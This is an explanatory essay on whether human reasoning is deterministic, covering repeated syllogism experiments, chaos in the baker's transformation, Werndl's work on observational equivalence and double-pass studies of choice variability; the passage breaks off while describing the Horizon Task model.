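# Is human reasoning deterministic at root? Apparent randomness in people and in language models

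## What "deterministic" and "random" mean when said of reasoning

Determinism is the idea that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Applied to human reasoning, it would mean that a person's conclusions follow inevitably from their state and whatever reaches them from outside. The idea is ancient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, its mathematical analysis began in the eighteenth century, and there is still no agreement on whether determinism is true or whether anyone could find out.

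The question of whether reasoning is deterministic arises because people often give different answers when they meet the same problem twice. So do language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by choosing one likely fragment after another. "Reasoning" here means moving from evidence or premises to a conclusion because they support it, so a lucky guess does not count.

Psychologists who study reasoning often use syllogisms, short arguments in which people are given two premises and must supply the conclusion. In one hard example, the premises are that no artist keeps bees and that every beekeeper is a chemist. Most people conclude that no artist is a chemist, but an artist could be a chemist who doesn't keep bees. The premises imply only that some chemists, namely the beekeepers, are not artists.

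*Individuals become more logical without feedback* (Ragni, Riesterer and colleagues, 2018) revisits a 1978 experiment in which 20 Columbia undergraduates worked through all 64 forms of the syllogism, then unexpectedly had to do it again about a week later. On problems of the beekeeper form, nobody gave the valid conclusion the first time, but three students did the second time. Each of those three gave a different answer to the same logical problem. What would make that change random?

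On average, a student changed 27.5 of the 64 answers, with a range of 15 to 39. The changes followed patterns. Correct answers rose from 58% to 68%, and 19 of the 20 students improved. When students changed a conclusion, they almost never switched between affirmative and negative. Among the problems with a valid conclusion, students changed 79% of their answers to those that call for a search for counterexamples, as the beekeeper problem does, and 52% of their answers to those where the obvious first conclusion is right.

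Practice probably explains part of this. Dames, Klauer and Ragni (2021), in *The stability of syllogistic reasoning performance over time*, gave the same 64 forms to 100 people in two sessions a week apart. Participants improved during the first session, started the second at the level they had reached, and then improved no further. They improved only on syllogisms that have a valid conclusion, whereas the 1978 students also got better at recognising when nothing follows. Neither study can explain why a particular student changed a particular answer.

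### Determined, predictable, noisy

A system is deterministic when its complete state at one time, together with its inputs, fixes its later states. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives a simple example. A wheel clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The wheel's current position and the lever's setting determine its next position. If *s* is the present state, *x* the input and *s′* the next state, then *s′* = *F*(*s*, *x*), where *F* gives exactly one result for each pair.

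Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, defines a "determinate machine" in nearly the same way and adds that the term refers to "a way of behaving, not to a material thing". Ashby's examples range from a clock to the courtship of sticklebacks, in which each fish's movement triggers the other's next movement. Under this definition, whether a system is a brain or a chip does not settle whether it is determinate.

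In a stochastic process, the present state and inputs determine only the probability of each possible next state *s′*. The usual example is a radioactive atom, which has some chance of decaying within the year regardless of what anyone believes about it.

"Stochastic" can also describe a model of reasoning, even if the process being modelled is not stochastic. Ragni and colleagues modelled their students with a program, mReasoner, in which one number stands for the probability that a reasoner looks for a counterexample to the first conclusion that comes to mind. The best-fitting value rose from 0.66 in the first session to 0.75 in the second. The fit does not imply that the students' reasoning involved chance, because the 0.66 could just as well summarise many causes that the modellers had no record of, such as tiredness or the problem that came just before. (They did not know the order in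 which the students had met the problems.) Ragni and colleagues place their theory in a tradition that embraces "non-determinism", by which they mean that the theory allows several routes to an answer, some intuitive and some deliberate. The theory leaves open what selects the route on a given day.

Predictability is different again, because it depends on the predictor's knowledge and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism, determinism and predictability are, for finite agents, "simply not logically connected at all". Turing put a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. The program followed fixed rules, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. Chaotic systems can also be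 determined yet unpredictable, because tiny differences in their starting state grow until the outcomes are unrelated.

Random events can also be predictable in large numbers. Suppose each of 10,000 atoms has an even chance of decaying within the year. Nobody can predict whether a particular atom will decay, but roughly 5,000 will, and the count will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. So a psychologist's ability to forecast how a large group will answer the beekeeper problem is poor evidence that each answer was inevitable. Failing to forecast one student's answer also doesn't show that chance produced it.

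Noise is variation that a given model or observer does not account for, whatever its cause. In research on expert judgement, the word has a narrower meaning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors define as "unwanted variability in judgements that should ideally be identical". They call the part that arises when the same person judges the same case twice *occasion noise*. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* measured it in professional examiners. They compared samples of handwriting and received some of the same samples again a median of 70 cases later, often with little chance of remembering them. They repeated 68% of their conclusions exactly and 92% to within one step on the scale, while 1% changed from one extreme to the other. Most of the changes were in how strongly they stated a conclusion. This variation is noise in both senses for anyone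 relying on the examiner, but the percentages don't show whether it is also due to chance.

Much of what passes for noise may come from hidden inputs, which affect the outcome but which the observer does not record or hold fixed. If Turing's wheel is behind a screen so that only the lamp shows, and somebody else works the lever at whim, the lamp comes on at irregular intervals, and an observer might reasonably start estimating probabilities. Removing the screen would show that the lever causes the irregularity. Even with the lever left alone, someone who glances once at a dark lamp cannot tell whether it will be lit a second later, because the lamp is dark in two of the wheel's three positions and only one of them comes just before the lit one. As Werndl explains in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, an observation is usually coarser than the state observed,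 which is why the same data can sometimes fit a deterministic description and a stochastic one equally well.

In ordinary speech, "random" has at least two meanings. It can mean that chance produced an outcome, or that a series of outcomes has no visible pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* separates the two, noting that chance is a property of the process and cannot be inferred from the result. A coin that lands heads after a toss looks the same as one that somebody placed heads up. A lack of visible pattern doesn't show that chance was involved either. Turing pointed out that a machine that chooses by throwing a die and one that chooses by the digits of pi will normally look alike from outside, although a fixed rule generates every digit of pi.

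So we cannot tell from the student's two answers alone whether the change was random in the sense that matters here. It was random in that sense only if the student could have given either answer from exactly the same state, under exactly the same influences.

### What counts as an input

A claim that something is deterministic means little until someone specifies its state and its inputs. Suppose the only input is the logical form of the problem, and the student's state is ignored. The claim is then that the logical form alone determines the answer, and the 1978 students refute it, since they changed their answers an average of 27.5 times each. Including last week's practice as an input helps explain some of the changes, and including the order of the problems, the hours of sleep, and the conversation on the way in may explain more. Each addition makes the claim more plausible and harder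 to test.

It is difficult to know how much to include when listing the causes that determine an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism describes a woman, Mary, who notices a bright blue star, Sirius, one night and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier the star's light had not yet entered the solar system, so a complete description of the solar system at that time would not have determined what she did. The description would have to cover everything within a light-month of her. Everyday causes raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The start of a football match may be enough to send a man to the fridge for a beer, unless the phone is about to ring with bad news, and the list of possible exceptions is endless.

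If the list of what counts as state and input includes enough detail, no combination ever occurs twice. Any record of answers will then fit some function, even if that function is just a table with one row for each occasion, and the claim that reasoning is deterministic risks becoming empty. To have content, determinism must also require the function to be a law, something that holds across many cases and could turn out wrong in a new one.

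The other way to give it a definite meaning is a replay, which means running the system again from the same complete state with the same inputs. This takes a few seconds with Turing's wheel, but nobody knows how to do it with a person. Asking someone the same question again is not a replay, because they have usually learned something by answering the first time. This seems to me the main reason the debate about people has to rely on indirect evidence.

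### Four claims in one sentence

"Human reasoning is deterministic" can mean at least four different things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean that physical law and the state of the world together determine each event in a brain. It can also mean that a description of neurons in terms of voltages, connections and firing rates is enough to determine what the network does next. A psychologist may mean that a person's answer is a function of the question, and a logician or a teacher may mean that good reasoning follows rules.

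The physical claim could be true and the claim about neurons false. Two brains might match in every voltage and firing rate but differ in the arrangement of their molecules, and that difference might make a neuron fire in one brain and not the other. Physics would then determine what each brain does next, but the voltages and firing rates alone would not. The reverse is also possible. Ashby mentions a culture of bacteria whose numbers double every hour. The count can follow that rule closely even if chance determines which cell divides next. The activity of a large group of neurons might likewise follow a rule even if chance affects what its individual molecules do.

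Psychologists have often assumed that the question determines the answer. Ragni and colleagues describe the tacit assumption that the reasoning system is "deterministic but noisy", meaning that its conclusions are stable apart from small random variations. Their data are strong evidence against this, because when people's answers changed, they mostly moved towards the right one, which noise would not explain. The data do not count against physical determinism, though, since a fully determined student whose state has changed in a week can give a new answer. Conversely, an adult asked for seven plus five will say twelve every time, and would presumably still do so if every atom in the adult's brain were subject to chance.

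Philosophers disagree about whether these differences of level leave alternatives open to an agent in the sense that free will requires. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that an agent can have several possible actions even if physics allows only one future. An agent's state, described in terms of beliefs, desires and surroundings, is coarser than the physical state, so several physical states with different futures can correspond to the same agent state. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, replies with a probabilistic model, built on assumptions to which List's approach is committed, in which physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. The example of the wheel and its lamp is enough to show the more modest point that a coarse description can leave open what a finer one settles.

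The claim about rules differs from the others because it concerns how people ought to reason. Turing separates "rules of conduct", such as stopping at a red light, which a person can know and act on, from "laws of behaviour", such as that a man will squeak if someone pinches him. He agrees that no set of rules of conduct could cover every eventuality, such as a fault that lights the red and the green together. But he rejects the inference that humans therefore cannot be machines, because a person without a complete set of rules of conduct may still be subject to a complete set of laws of behaviour.

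Deterministic reasoning can be bad reasoning. Someone who never looks for counterexamples could give the same wrong answer to the beekeeper problem every time. A reasoner can also follow the rules of logic while leaving much to chance. Turing observes that each stage of a logical argument permits very many steps, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both are sound. If someone chose each permitted step by throwing a die, two attempts at the same proof would take different paths, and one might never reach the conclusion, but neither would contain an invalid step.

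## How a deterministic system can look random, and whether observation can tell

### A fixed rule with a hidden input

Answers can vary from one occasion to the next without being random. For example, a unit that must answer A or B might add two numbers, the evidence for A (*e*) and a fluctuation (*h*) that outside observers don't record, and answer A whenever *e* + *h* is greater than zero. The rule never changes and contains no probabilities.

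Suppose the evidence is 0.5 on every trial and the fluctuation follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unit answers A whenever *h* is above −0.5, which happens on about 69% of trials. If successive fluctuations are unrelated, two attempts at the same question will give different answers about 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31). The unit answers A on 50% of trials when the evidence is 0, 84% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 2. An observer who plotted these percentages would see a smooth curve and might well conclude that the unit tosses a weighted coin.

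The fluctuation doesn't have to be random either. It could be the sum of 100 small influences, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. In a student, these might include tiredness, the previous problem and a draught from the window. If the influences vary independently and each is positive as often as negative, their sum has a standard deviation of 1 and the unit still answers A about 69% of the time, even if every influence has an ordinary cause.

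So the 69% describes the unit together with everything the observer has left out. Suppose the observer records influences that account for three quarters of the variance in *h*, which leaves an unrecorded part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The unit works exactly as before, but the observer can predict its answers more accurately. The unit will answer A on 98% of the trials where the recorded part adds up to 0.5, and on 2% of those where it adds up to −1.5.

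A tossed coin works in much the same way. In *Indeterminism or Instability, Does It Matter?* (1991), the philosopher Patrick Suppes describes an idealised coin that meets no air resistance and doesn't bounce. Its upward speed and rate of spin at launch determine which face lands up. For almost any probability distribution of these speeds, the probability of heads approaches one half as the launch gets faster, because a fast coin turns over so many times that a tiny change in the launch swaps heads for tails, and the thrower's habits average out. Suppes writes that randomness enters this analysis "only through the absence of knowledge of initial conditions".

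### Chaos

In both of these examples the variation comes from outside, from the 100 influences or from the thrower's hand. A chaotic system can behave irregularly with no outside supply. The standard illustration is the baker's transformation, which takes its name from the kneading of dough. The state is a point in a square whose sides have length 1, with coordinates *x* and *y*. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left:

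- if *x* is less than 1/2, the point (*x*, *y*) moves to (2*x*, *y*/2);
- otherwise it moves to (2*x* − 1, (*y* + 1)/2).

Werndl notes that the same rule describes a particle that bounces off several mirrors, without friction, and keeps returning to the square.

Now suppose an observer can see only which of 16 equal cells the particle is in. The cells form a four-by-four grid, and their numbers run from left to right, starting with the bottom row. This grid is an *observation function*, a rule that turns a system's full state into the coarser value an observer sees. From the start (0.824, 0.4125), the first ten steps go like this:

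| Step | *x* | *y* | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.824 | 0.4125 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.7063 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.8531 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.4266 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.7133 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.3566 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.1783 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.472 | 0.5892 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.944 | 0.2946 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.888 | 0.6473 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.8236 | 16 |

The particle visits cell 8 twice. It goes on to cell 11 after one visit and to cell 12 after the other, so an observer who has only the last column would see the same situation lead to different outcomes.

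The full state explains the difference. In cell 8, *x* is between 0.75 and 1, and *y* is between 0.25 and 0.5. One step later, *y* is between 0.625 and 0.75, so the particle is in the third row from the bottom. It lands in cell 11 if *x* was below 0.875, as 0.824 was, and in cell 12 otherwise, as with 0.944. These two halves of cell 8 have equal areas, so if every starting point in the square is equally likely, each successor has a probability of 1/2. The same holds for all 16 cells, and knowing which cells the particle visited earlier doesn't change these probabilities.

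Writing the coordinates in binary shows where the apparent coin tosses come from. In binary, 0.824 begins 0.110100101111, and 0.4125 begins 0.01. Doubling *x* moves its digits one place left, and the digit that drops off the front becomes the first digit of *y*. The observer knows the first two digits of each coordinate from the cell. After one step, the new cell gives four digits, three of which the observer already knew. The only new one was the third digit of *x* before the step. That digit is 0 for half of all possible starting points and 1 for the other half, so it behaves like a fair coin toss.

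But the digit was part of the starting state. The rule adds no randomness and only reveals further digits of that state, one at a time. Together, the eleven observations in the table give the same information as a single, more precise measurement of the original *x*, placing it between 0.82397 and 0.82422. Ordinary software stores such a number to 53 binary digits. If a program applies the rule exactly, *x* reaches zero within 53 steps and stays there, because no digits are left.

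The same shifting of digits makes the system chaotic, because an error in *x* doubles at every step. If the particle had started at 0.825, the first six observations would have been the same, but the seventh would have been cell 4 instead of cell 3. Two steps later, the two paths would be on opposite sides of the square. Measuring *x* a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

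Chaos of this kind also occurs under Newton's law of gravity. Suppes describes two bodies of equal mass that orbit each other in ellipses, while a third, too light to affect them, moves up and down a line through their centre of mass, perpendicular to the plane of their orbits. Each time the third body crosses that plane, one can record how many full orbits the pair has completed since the last crossing. The mathematicians Sitnikov and Alekseev proved that, if the ellipses are not too elongated, there is a whole number such that any infinite sequence of counts at or above it is the record of a possible path. If one of those counts stands for heads and another for tails, every infinite sequence of coin tosses, however patternless, corresponds to some starting condition.

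Suppes concludes that the same phenomenon can be both deterministic and random. This is right if "random" means that the outcomes have no visible pattern, but wrong if it means that chance produced them. The system itself is deterministic, but whether its probabilities count as chance is disputed. One common reading treats the 1/2 as a long-run frequency, meaning that on almost every path, half of the visits to cell 8 lead to cell 11. List and Pivato (2015) go further in *Emergent Chance*, arguing that objective chance can exist at a higher level of description even when there is none at a lower level.

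### Pseudo-random numbers and finite machines

Starting from 0.824, *x* returns to 0.824 after exactly 100 steps. It has to repeat because 0.824 equals 103/125, and doubling a multiple of 1/125 and dropping any whole part always gives another multiple of 1/125, so *x* can take at most 125 values. From almost every other starting value *x* never repeats, because the binary digits of almost every number between 0 and 1 never settle into a repeating cycle.

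The rule "double, then subtract 125 if the result is 125 or more" has the form of a classic pseudo-random number generator. Such a generator computes a sequence by a fixed rule from a starting number, the *seed*, and a good one produces sequences that pass statistical tests for randomness. Here the seed is 103, and the rule gives 81, 37, 74, 23 and so on. Practical generators use much larger numbers and better rules.

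How random such a sequence looks depends on what the observer knows. Suppose someone sees only whether the particle is in the left or right half of the square. The first seven results are right, right, left, right, left, left, right, which looks like a run of coin tosses. These results place the starting *x* in an interval 1/128 wide. An observer who knows that *x* is a multiple of 1/125 can work out that it must be 103/125 and predict every later result. An observer who has seen the same results but doesn't know this has no better than an even chance of guessing the eighth.

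Any deterministic machine with a finite number of states and no inputs must eventually repeat itself. If it has *N* possible states, then after at most *N* steps it must return to an earlier state. Since each state determines the next, it must then repeat the same sequence forever. The digits of pi in Turing's example never settle into a cycle, so a machine that went on computing them would need more and more storage, and its number of states would have no limit.

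A deterministic machine with finite memory and no inputs must eventually repeat itself, but watching for repetition rarely helps to identify one in practice. A machine with 64 bits of memory has about 18 billion billion states, and at a billion steps a second it could run for up to 585 years before repeating. A repeated stretch of output is also weak evidence, because different internal states can produce the same output. A machine that receives inputs need not repeat at all, because the same state can lead to different next states when the input differs. People take in something new every waking second, so the lack of cycles in their answers is no evidence that chance affects them.

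### When two descriptions make the same predictions

The particle in the square can be described deterministically, by its exact positions, or stochastically, by jumps between cells with probability 1/2. Werndl calls these descriptions *observationally equivalent* relative to the 16-cell grid, because the same values can occur and each sequence of values has the same probability under both.

The two descriptions give the same probability for the run of eleven cells in the table. The stochastic description is a *Markov process*, in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one. It gives 1/16 to starting in cell 8 and 1/2 to each of the ten moves, so the whole run has a probability of 1/16,384. In the deterministic description, the probability of the run is the area covered by all the starting points that would produce it. Those points share the first twelve binary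 digits of *x* and the first two of *y*, so they fill a strip 1/4,096 wide and 1/4 high, with an area of 1/16,384. The two descriptions agree for every other run too, so no record of cells, however long, can favour one over the other.

The equivalence requires a many-to-one observation function, meaning that different states can produce the same observed value. For example, the points (0.824, 0.4125) and (0.944, 0.2946) both appear as cell 8. If every state had its own observed value, each value would always have the same successor, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the description would still be deterministic. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, considers the requirement harmless in most cases, because the deterministic systems that scientists study typically have infinitely many states and scientists can distinguish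 only finitely many values.

For a large class of systems, refining the grid doesn't remove the uncertainty. Werndl proves that if no region of the space of states, other than those with probability 0 or 1, returns exactly onto itself after any number of steps, then any observation that distinguishes finitely many values has at least one value whose successor is uncertain. The baker's transformation and a Newtonian model of two hard balls colliding in a box both meet this condition.

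A deterministic system can look random without being chaotic. Take a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a full turn at every step, say 0.1414…. Two points that start close together stay close for ever, so the motion is not chaotic. But an observer who sees only whether the point is in the upper or the lower half of the circle cannot be sure which half it will be in next, because it changes halves on about 28% of steps. A long record of halves gradually narrows down where on the circle the point must be, so an observer who knows the rule becomes more and more certain. With the baker's transformation, which is chaotic, even an infinitely long record of past cells would not determine the next digit.

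Conversely, every stochastic process has a deterministic equivalent. Its state is a complete list of the process's past and future outcomes. At each step the list shifts by one place, and the observer sees only the entry at position zero. The state fixes everything that follows, and the observed values have the same probabilities as in the original process.

Werndl (2011), in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, calls this construction "a cheat" from a philosophical point of view and compares it to arguing that Fred died later because he was fatally wounded at noon. The conclusion follows only because the premise already contains it. Applied to a student, the construction explains no more than a table listing the student's answer on each occasion, but it does mean that no set of answers can rule out determinism as such.

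A more interesting result would be a match between a deterministic system and a stochastic process that scientists actually use. According to Werndl, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov expected no such match. He and others introduced a quantity, now called Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, that measures the maximum new information that observations of a deterministic system can yield. Kolmogorov thought it would be zero for the deterministic systems found in science and positive for those that imitate stochastic processes.

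From the 1960s, mathematicians found that many ordinary models have positive entropy, among them colliding hard balls and a ball on a billiard table with rounded obstacles. With the right ball speed and observation function, the billiard table can even imitate any *semi-Markov process*, which stays in each outcome for a set time and then jumps to another with probabilities that depend only on the outcome it is leaving. The observation function may be too contrived to use in practice, though in other cases it is natural. An observer of the baker's particle might well care only whether it is on the left or the right, and that record behaves exactly like a series of fair coin tosses.

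Some deterministic systems match Markov processes at every level of observation, not only when the observations are crude. For the baker's transformation, we can divide the square into a grid of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ cells. A grid of 256 by 256 cells is enough to locate the particle to within a hundredth of the side of the square. Each of these 65,536 cells still has exactly two possible successors, each with a probability of 1/2, because each step reveals one new binary digit. However small an error the observer can detect, a fine enough grid gives a Markov process that stays within it.

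However, no deterministic system of the kind used in science can match a *Bernoulli process* at every level of observation. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent throws of the same die, which may be biased. In the 16-cell grid, only cells 11 and 12 can follow cell 8, whereas a fair 16-sided die could show any face next. Once an observation is fine enough to reveal this kind of dependence, every finer one will reveal it too. Merging some faces of a die only produces another die, so if the finer record consisted of independent throws, the coarser record would too.

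Dependence on the past gives observers only limited help in telling a deterministic system from a stochastic one. It rules out independent throws, but many stochastic processes also depend on the past. Scientists use Markov processes throughout physics, biology and the social sciences without taking this dependence as a sign of hidden determinism. Werndl concludes that no general difference in the probabilities themselves marks a phenomenon as deterministic or stochastic.

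After discussing the result about semi-Markov processes, Ornstein and Weiss (1991) went further in *Statistical properties of chaotic systems* and suggested that there may be "no philosophical distinction" between processes governed by roulette wheels and those governed by Newton's laws. Werndl rejects this because the concepts remain distinct whatever the predictions are. That seems right, because the full state allows only one next step in a deterministic process and several in a random one, even if nobody can observe that state.

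### Whether finer observation can settle the matter

Suppes argued in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (1993) that when a deterministic and a stochastic description make the same predictions, the evidence supports both equally well. Winnie disagreed in *Deterministic chaos and the nature of chance* (1996). Suppose that scientists observe a system more and more finely, and each time find that a single value at the previous level covers several values at the new one. They can still build a stochastic model at each level, but they keep having to replace it with one at a smaller scale. Winnie holds that this pattern gives "ample—inductive—reason for believing that the deterministic model is correct".

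The baker's particle shows why this argument is appealing. An observer who sees only left and right might think the sequence is as random as coin flips. An observer with the 16-cell grid finds that the sequence depends on details the first observer missed, but is still left with some uncertainty. A finer grid would explain part of that uncertainty and leave some of its own. After enough rounds, an observer could easily conclude that a hidden detail is always responsible.

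Werndl replies that the argument works only if observations can, in principle, become finer without limit. In that case the argument is hardly needed, since only the deterministic description allows for endlessly finer states, and so only it fits what observers would find. Scientists actually have to choose between descriptions that agree on everything they can currently observe, and the argument fails to settle that choice.

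For example, suppose that the best instruments can distinguish 256 cells, in a 16-by-16 grid. Suppose also that the particle really does jump by chance among the 65,536 cells of the much finer grid, and has no position more exact than its cell. As the instruments improved from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 to 16 by 16, observers would have found new detail every time, and the records at every stage would have had the same probabilities as those of the deterministic particle. Winnie's conclusion would be false even though all of the premises held.

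Werndl's own proposal relies on indirect evidence. Data from animal breeders concern artificial selection, but biologists still count them in favour of natural selection, because a single well-confirmed theory of evolution covers both. Similarly, if two descriptions make the same predictions about a system but only one belongs to a theory with successes elsewhere, evidence for that theory counts in favour of that description. The theory has to be well confirmed independently, because otherwise anyone could join two unrelated claims with "and", call the result a theory, and use evidence for one claim to support the other.

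This test favours the deterministic description of the particle bouncing between mirrors. That description follows from Newtonian mechanics, which many other observations support, whereas the description in terms of jumps between cells doesn't follow from any theory of its own. The test can also favour a stochastic description. Statistical mechanics provides one for how the temperature and pressure of a gas change. The deterministic alternative at the same level relies on the trick of writing the gas's complete future into its state, which no theory supports.

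Werndl's test is limited because its answer depends on how much confidence scientists have in the surrounding theory, and on the level at which that theory applies. Newtonian mechanics may be an excellent reason to treat an idealised billiard ball as deterministic, but it doesn't settle how matter behaves at small scales. When neither the deterministic nor the indeterministic description belongs to a well-confirmed theory, the test gives no answer.

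### What answers alone can tell about a mind

A person's answer is also the value of a very coarse observation function. A student could be in any of an enormous number of different states and still conclude that no artist is a chemist. These states look the same from the outside but may lead to different answers next week. Ragni and colleagues fitted a probability of 0.66 to their students, but a deterministic model exists that predicts exactly the same answers, and no further answers from the students could show which model is correct.

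Answers can still rule out more specific claims. The students' changed answers, for example, ruled out the claim that the question alone determines the answer. If a person's choice depends on their previous one, their choices are not independent coin tosses. If answers change with the time of day, then the time of day, or something that varies with it, was a hidden input. And if a hypothesis is precise enough, such as that the results come from a known generator with only 125 possible seeds, seven results can be enough to settle whether it is true. But each of these findings concerns a particular description of the process behind the answers, and none shows whether that process is deterministic.

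Two threshold units would look alike from outside, like Turing's die and digits of pi, if one took its fluctuations from a good pseudo-random generator and the other from radioactive decay. Replaying the generator from its seed would tell them apart, but researchers can't do this with people.

One could also argue against determinism from how badly we predict people. Suppes considers it absurd to suppose that anyone could ever determine the flow of talk between even two people. He also doubts that a detailed deterministic theory of vision is possible, noting that the human eye is sensitive to a single photon. The argument is weak if it rests on the failure to predict, because the results of a simple deterministic rule for doubling a number are also unpredictable. Suppes grants this, and says a defender of determinism could reply that speech and vision are just very complex, unstable deterministic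 systems.

Suppes's observation is more useful when combined with Werndl's test. If no well-confirmed theory yields a deterministic description of conversation, then such a description lacks the indirect support that Newtonian mechanics gives the deterministic description of the particle among its mirrors. But a stochastic description of conversation needs the same kind of support, and fitting the data isn't enough to provide it. Suppes also mentions that the existing theories of single cells involved in smell are probabilistic. If such a theory were well confirmed, it would be evidence for chance at the level of those cells, though perhaps not at the level of the molecules inside them.

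Evidence about whether a person or a model is deterministic therefore comes mostly from how it works: what its parts do, which theory describes them, and how well that theory has worked for other systems. An engineer who has the program, the seed and the inputs can be confident that a particular machine is deterministic. If a person gave identical answers, the question would stay open until we learned more from neuroscience and physics about the brain processes that produced them.

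## How much of the variation in people's choices follows from what they were shown

Nobody knows how to return a person to exactly the same state, but an experimenter can show them exactly the same stimulus again. If the person's answer changes, something other than the stimulus must have caused the change. If people repeat their answers more often than expected by chance, the stimulus must have influenced choices that may have looked random.

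Memory is the main obstacle to measuring how much a person's answers to the same question vary, because someone who recognises the question may repeat their earlier answer. Psychologists therefore choose stimuli that are hard to remember, hide the repeats among many similar trials, and count how often each person gives two different answers to the same stimulus.

### How much disagreement to expect

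Suppose a person picks A with probability *p* every time, and that whatever varies from trial to trial does so independently. The probability of picking A both times is *p*², and the probability of picking B both times is (1 − *p*)². The two answers differ in all the remaining cases, so the probability of disagreement is

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Someone who picks A 69% of the time, like the threshold unit with evidence of 0.5, should disagree with themselves on about 43% of pairs. The rate is highest, at 50%, for someone who picks A half the time, and zero if the stimulus fixes the choice.

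In a real experiment the stimuli vary, and *p* is an average over them. Suppose a person picks A 90% of the time on half of the stimuli and 10% of the time on the other half, for a reason the experimenter hasn't spotted. Overall the person picks A half the time, so the formula predicts 50% disagreement, but the actual rate on each stimulus is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The difference of 32 percentage points is twice the variance of the two probabilities (0.16) and comes entirely from the stimuli. The experimenter can therefore tell that something in the stimuli affects the choices without knowing what it is. Variation that looks like noise but recurs when exactly the same stimulus recurs is called *stimulus-driven variability*.

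The rate of agreement also limits how well anyone could predict the choices from the stimuli. Suppose a person agrees with themselves on 75% of pairs. If half of the stimuli fix the answer and the person in effect tosses a coin on the others, the best possible forecaster would be right 75% of the time. If the person instead has a favoured answer to every stimulus and gives it about 85% of the time, the rate of agreement is the same, but the best forecaster would be right about 85% of the time. That is the highest accuracy possible with 75% agreement, though a forecaster who also knew the hidden inputs might do better.

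### The double-pass method

Since the 1960s, perception researchers have shown participants the same stimuli twice, an approach called the double-pass method. In a typical experiment, a participant looks for a faint target, such as a letter, in a patch of random visual noise. The second half of the session repeats the displays from the first half, often in a different order but each with exactly the same noise as before. The researchers then estimate how much the participant's impressions vary because the displays differ, and how much they vary between two viewings of the same display.

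Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012) report in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* that, across a wide range of perceptual tasks, variation arising within people has on average 1.35 times the standard deviation of variation caused by the displays. The displays therefore account for about 35% of the variance in people's impressions (1/(1 + 1.35²)). On simple tasks the ratio is about 0.8, so the displays account for about 61%.

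Diependaele and colleagues then applied the method to word recognition. In a Dutch study, 39 participants had judged whether each of nearly 29,000 strings of letters was a real word. Block 50 repeated the 500 strings of block 1, and most participants reached it several weeks and more than 20,000 decisions later, so they are unlikely to have remembered their first answers. For words that occur fewer than ten times per million, the rate of consistent answers fell to near 50%. Researchers in this field had usually taken a "yes" to a real word as a sign that the participant knew it, which implies the same answer next time. Diependaele and colleagues estimate that even an optimal model could explain only 83–91% of the choices, the range implied by an agreement rate of about 83%.

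### Slot machines and secret repeats

Some psychologists think that people vary their choices because it is useful. A couple who always eat at the restaurant they love will never find a better one, so an occasional arbitrary choice can help, especially if they are staying in town for a while. Earlier experiments found that people's choices become more variable when they have more choices ahead of them. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) asked how much of this variability follows from what people were shown. They point out that a diner might avoid a favourite restaurant after seeing a former partner walk in, and that a scientist who didn't know this would mistake the change for randomness.

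Their experiment used the Horizon Task, in which participants play short games with two slot machines. One machine pays more on average, but individual payouts vary, so participants have to learn which one it is. The computer dictates the first four plays of each game, split either two and two or three and one between the machines. Participants then have either one free choice or six. The analysis uses only the first free choice, because at that point the two kinds of game differ only in how many choices remain.

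Eighty undergraduates took part. Participants played about 154 games on average, in about 23 minutes. Without telling them, Wang and Wilson repeated games several minutes apart, with the same four plays and payouts. They excluded 15 participants whose choices were not reliably better than chance, leaving 65, and report that including the 15 would not have changed the main results.

If the payouts alone fixed the choice, participants would have chosen the same machine both times. With noise that was fresh on every trial, their two choices would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of choosing a given machine. Wang and Wilson calculated this benchmark separately for each difference in average payout and each pattern of dictated plays, then averaged the results, so that obvious influences such as a large difference in payout could not by themselves push disagreement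 below it. The rate at which participants' choices differed was below the benchmark but far above zero, in both kinds of game and with both patterns of dictated plays. As a check, Wang and Wilson simulated a chooser whose noise was fresh on every trial, and it matched the benchmark.

They then fitted a model to estimate the size of each part. A participant picks the right-hand machine when the following sum is greater than zero:

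Δ*Q* = Δ*R* + *A*Δ*I* + *b* + *d* + *r*

Δ*R* is the difference between the average payouts the participant has seen on the right and on the left. Δ*I* is 1 if the participant has tried the right-hand machine less often, −1 if the left, and 0 if they have tried both equally, so *A* measures how much the participant values trying the less familiar machine. The constant *b* is a preference for one side. The last two terms are noise, with *d* keeping the same value both times a game appears and *r* drawn anew each time. The model is therefore a threshold unit with two sources of noise. Pairs of repeated games can separate the two because a larger *d* makes a participant more consistent and a larger *r* makes them less so.

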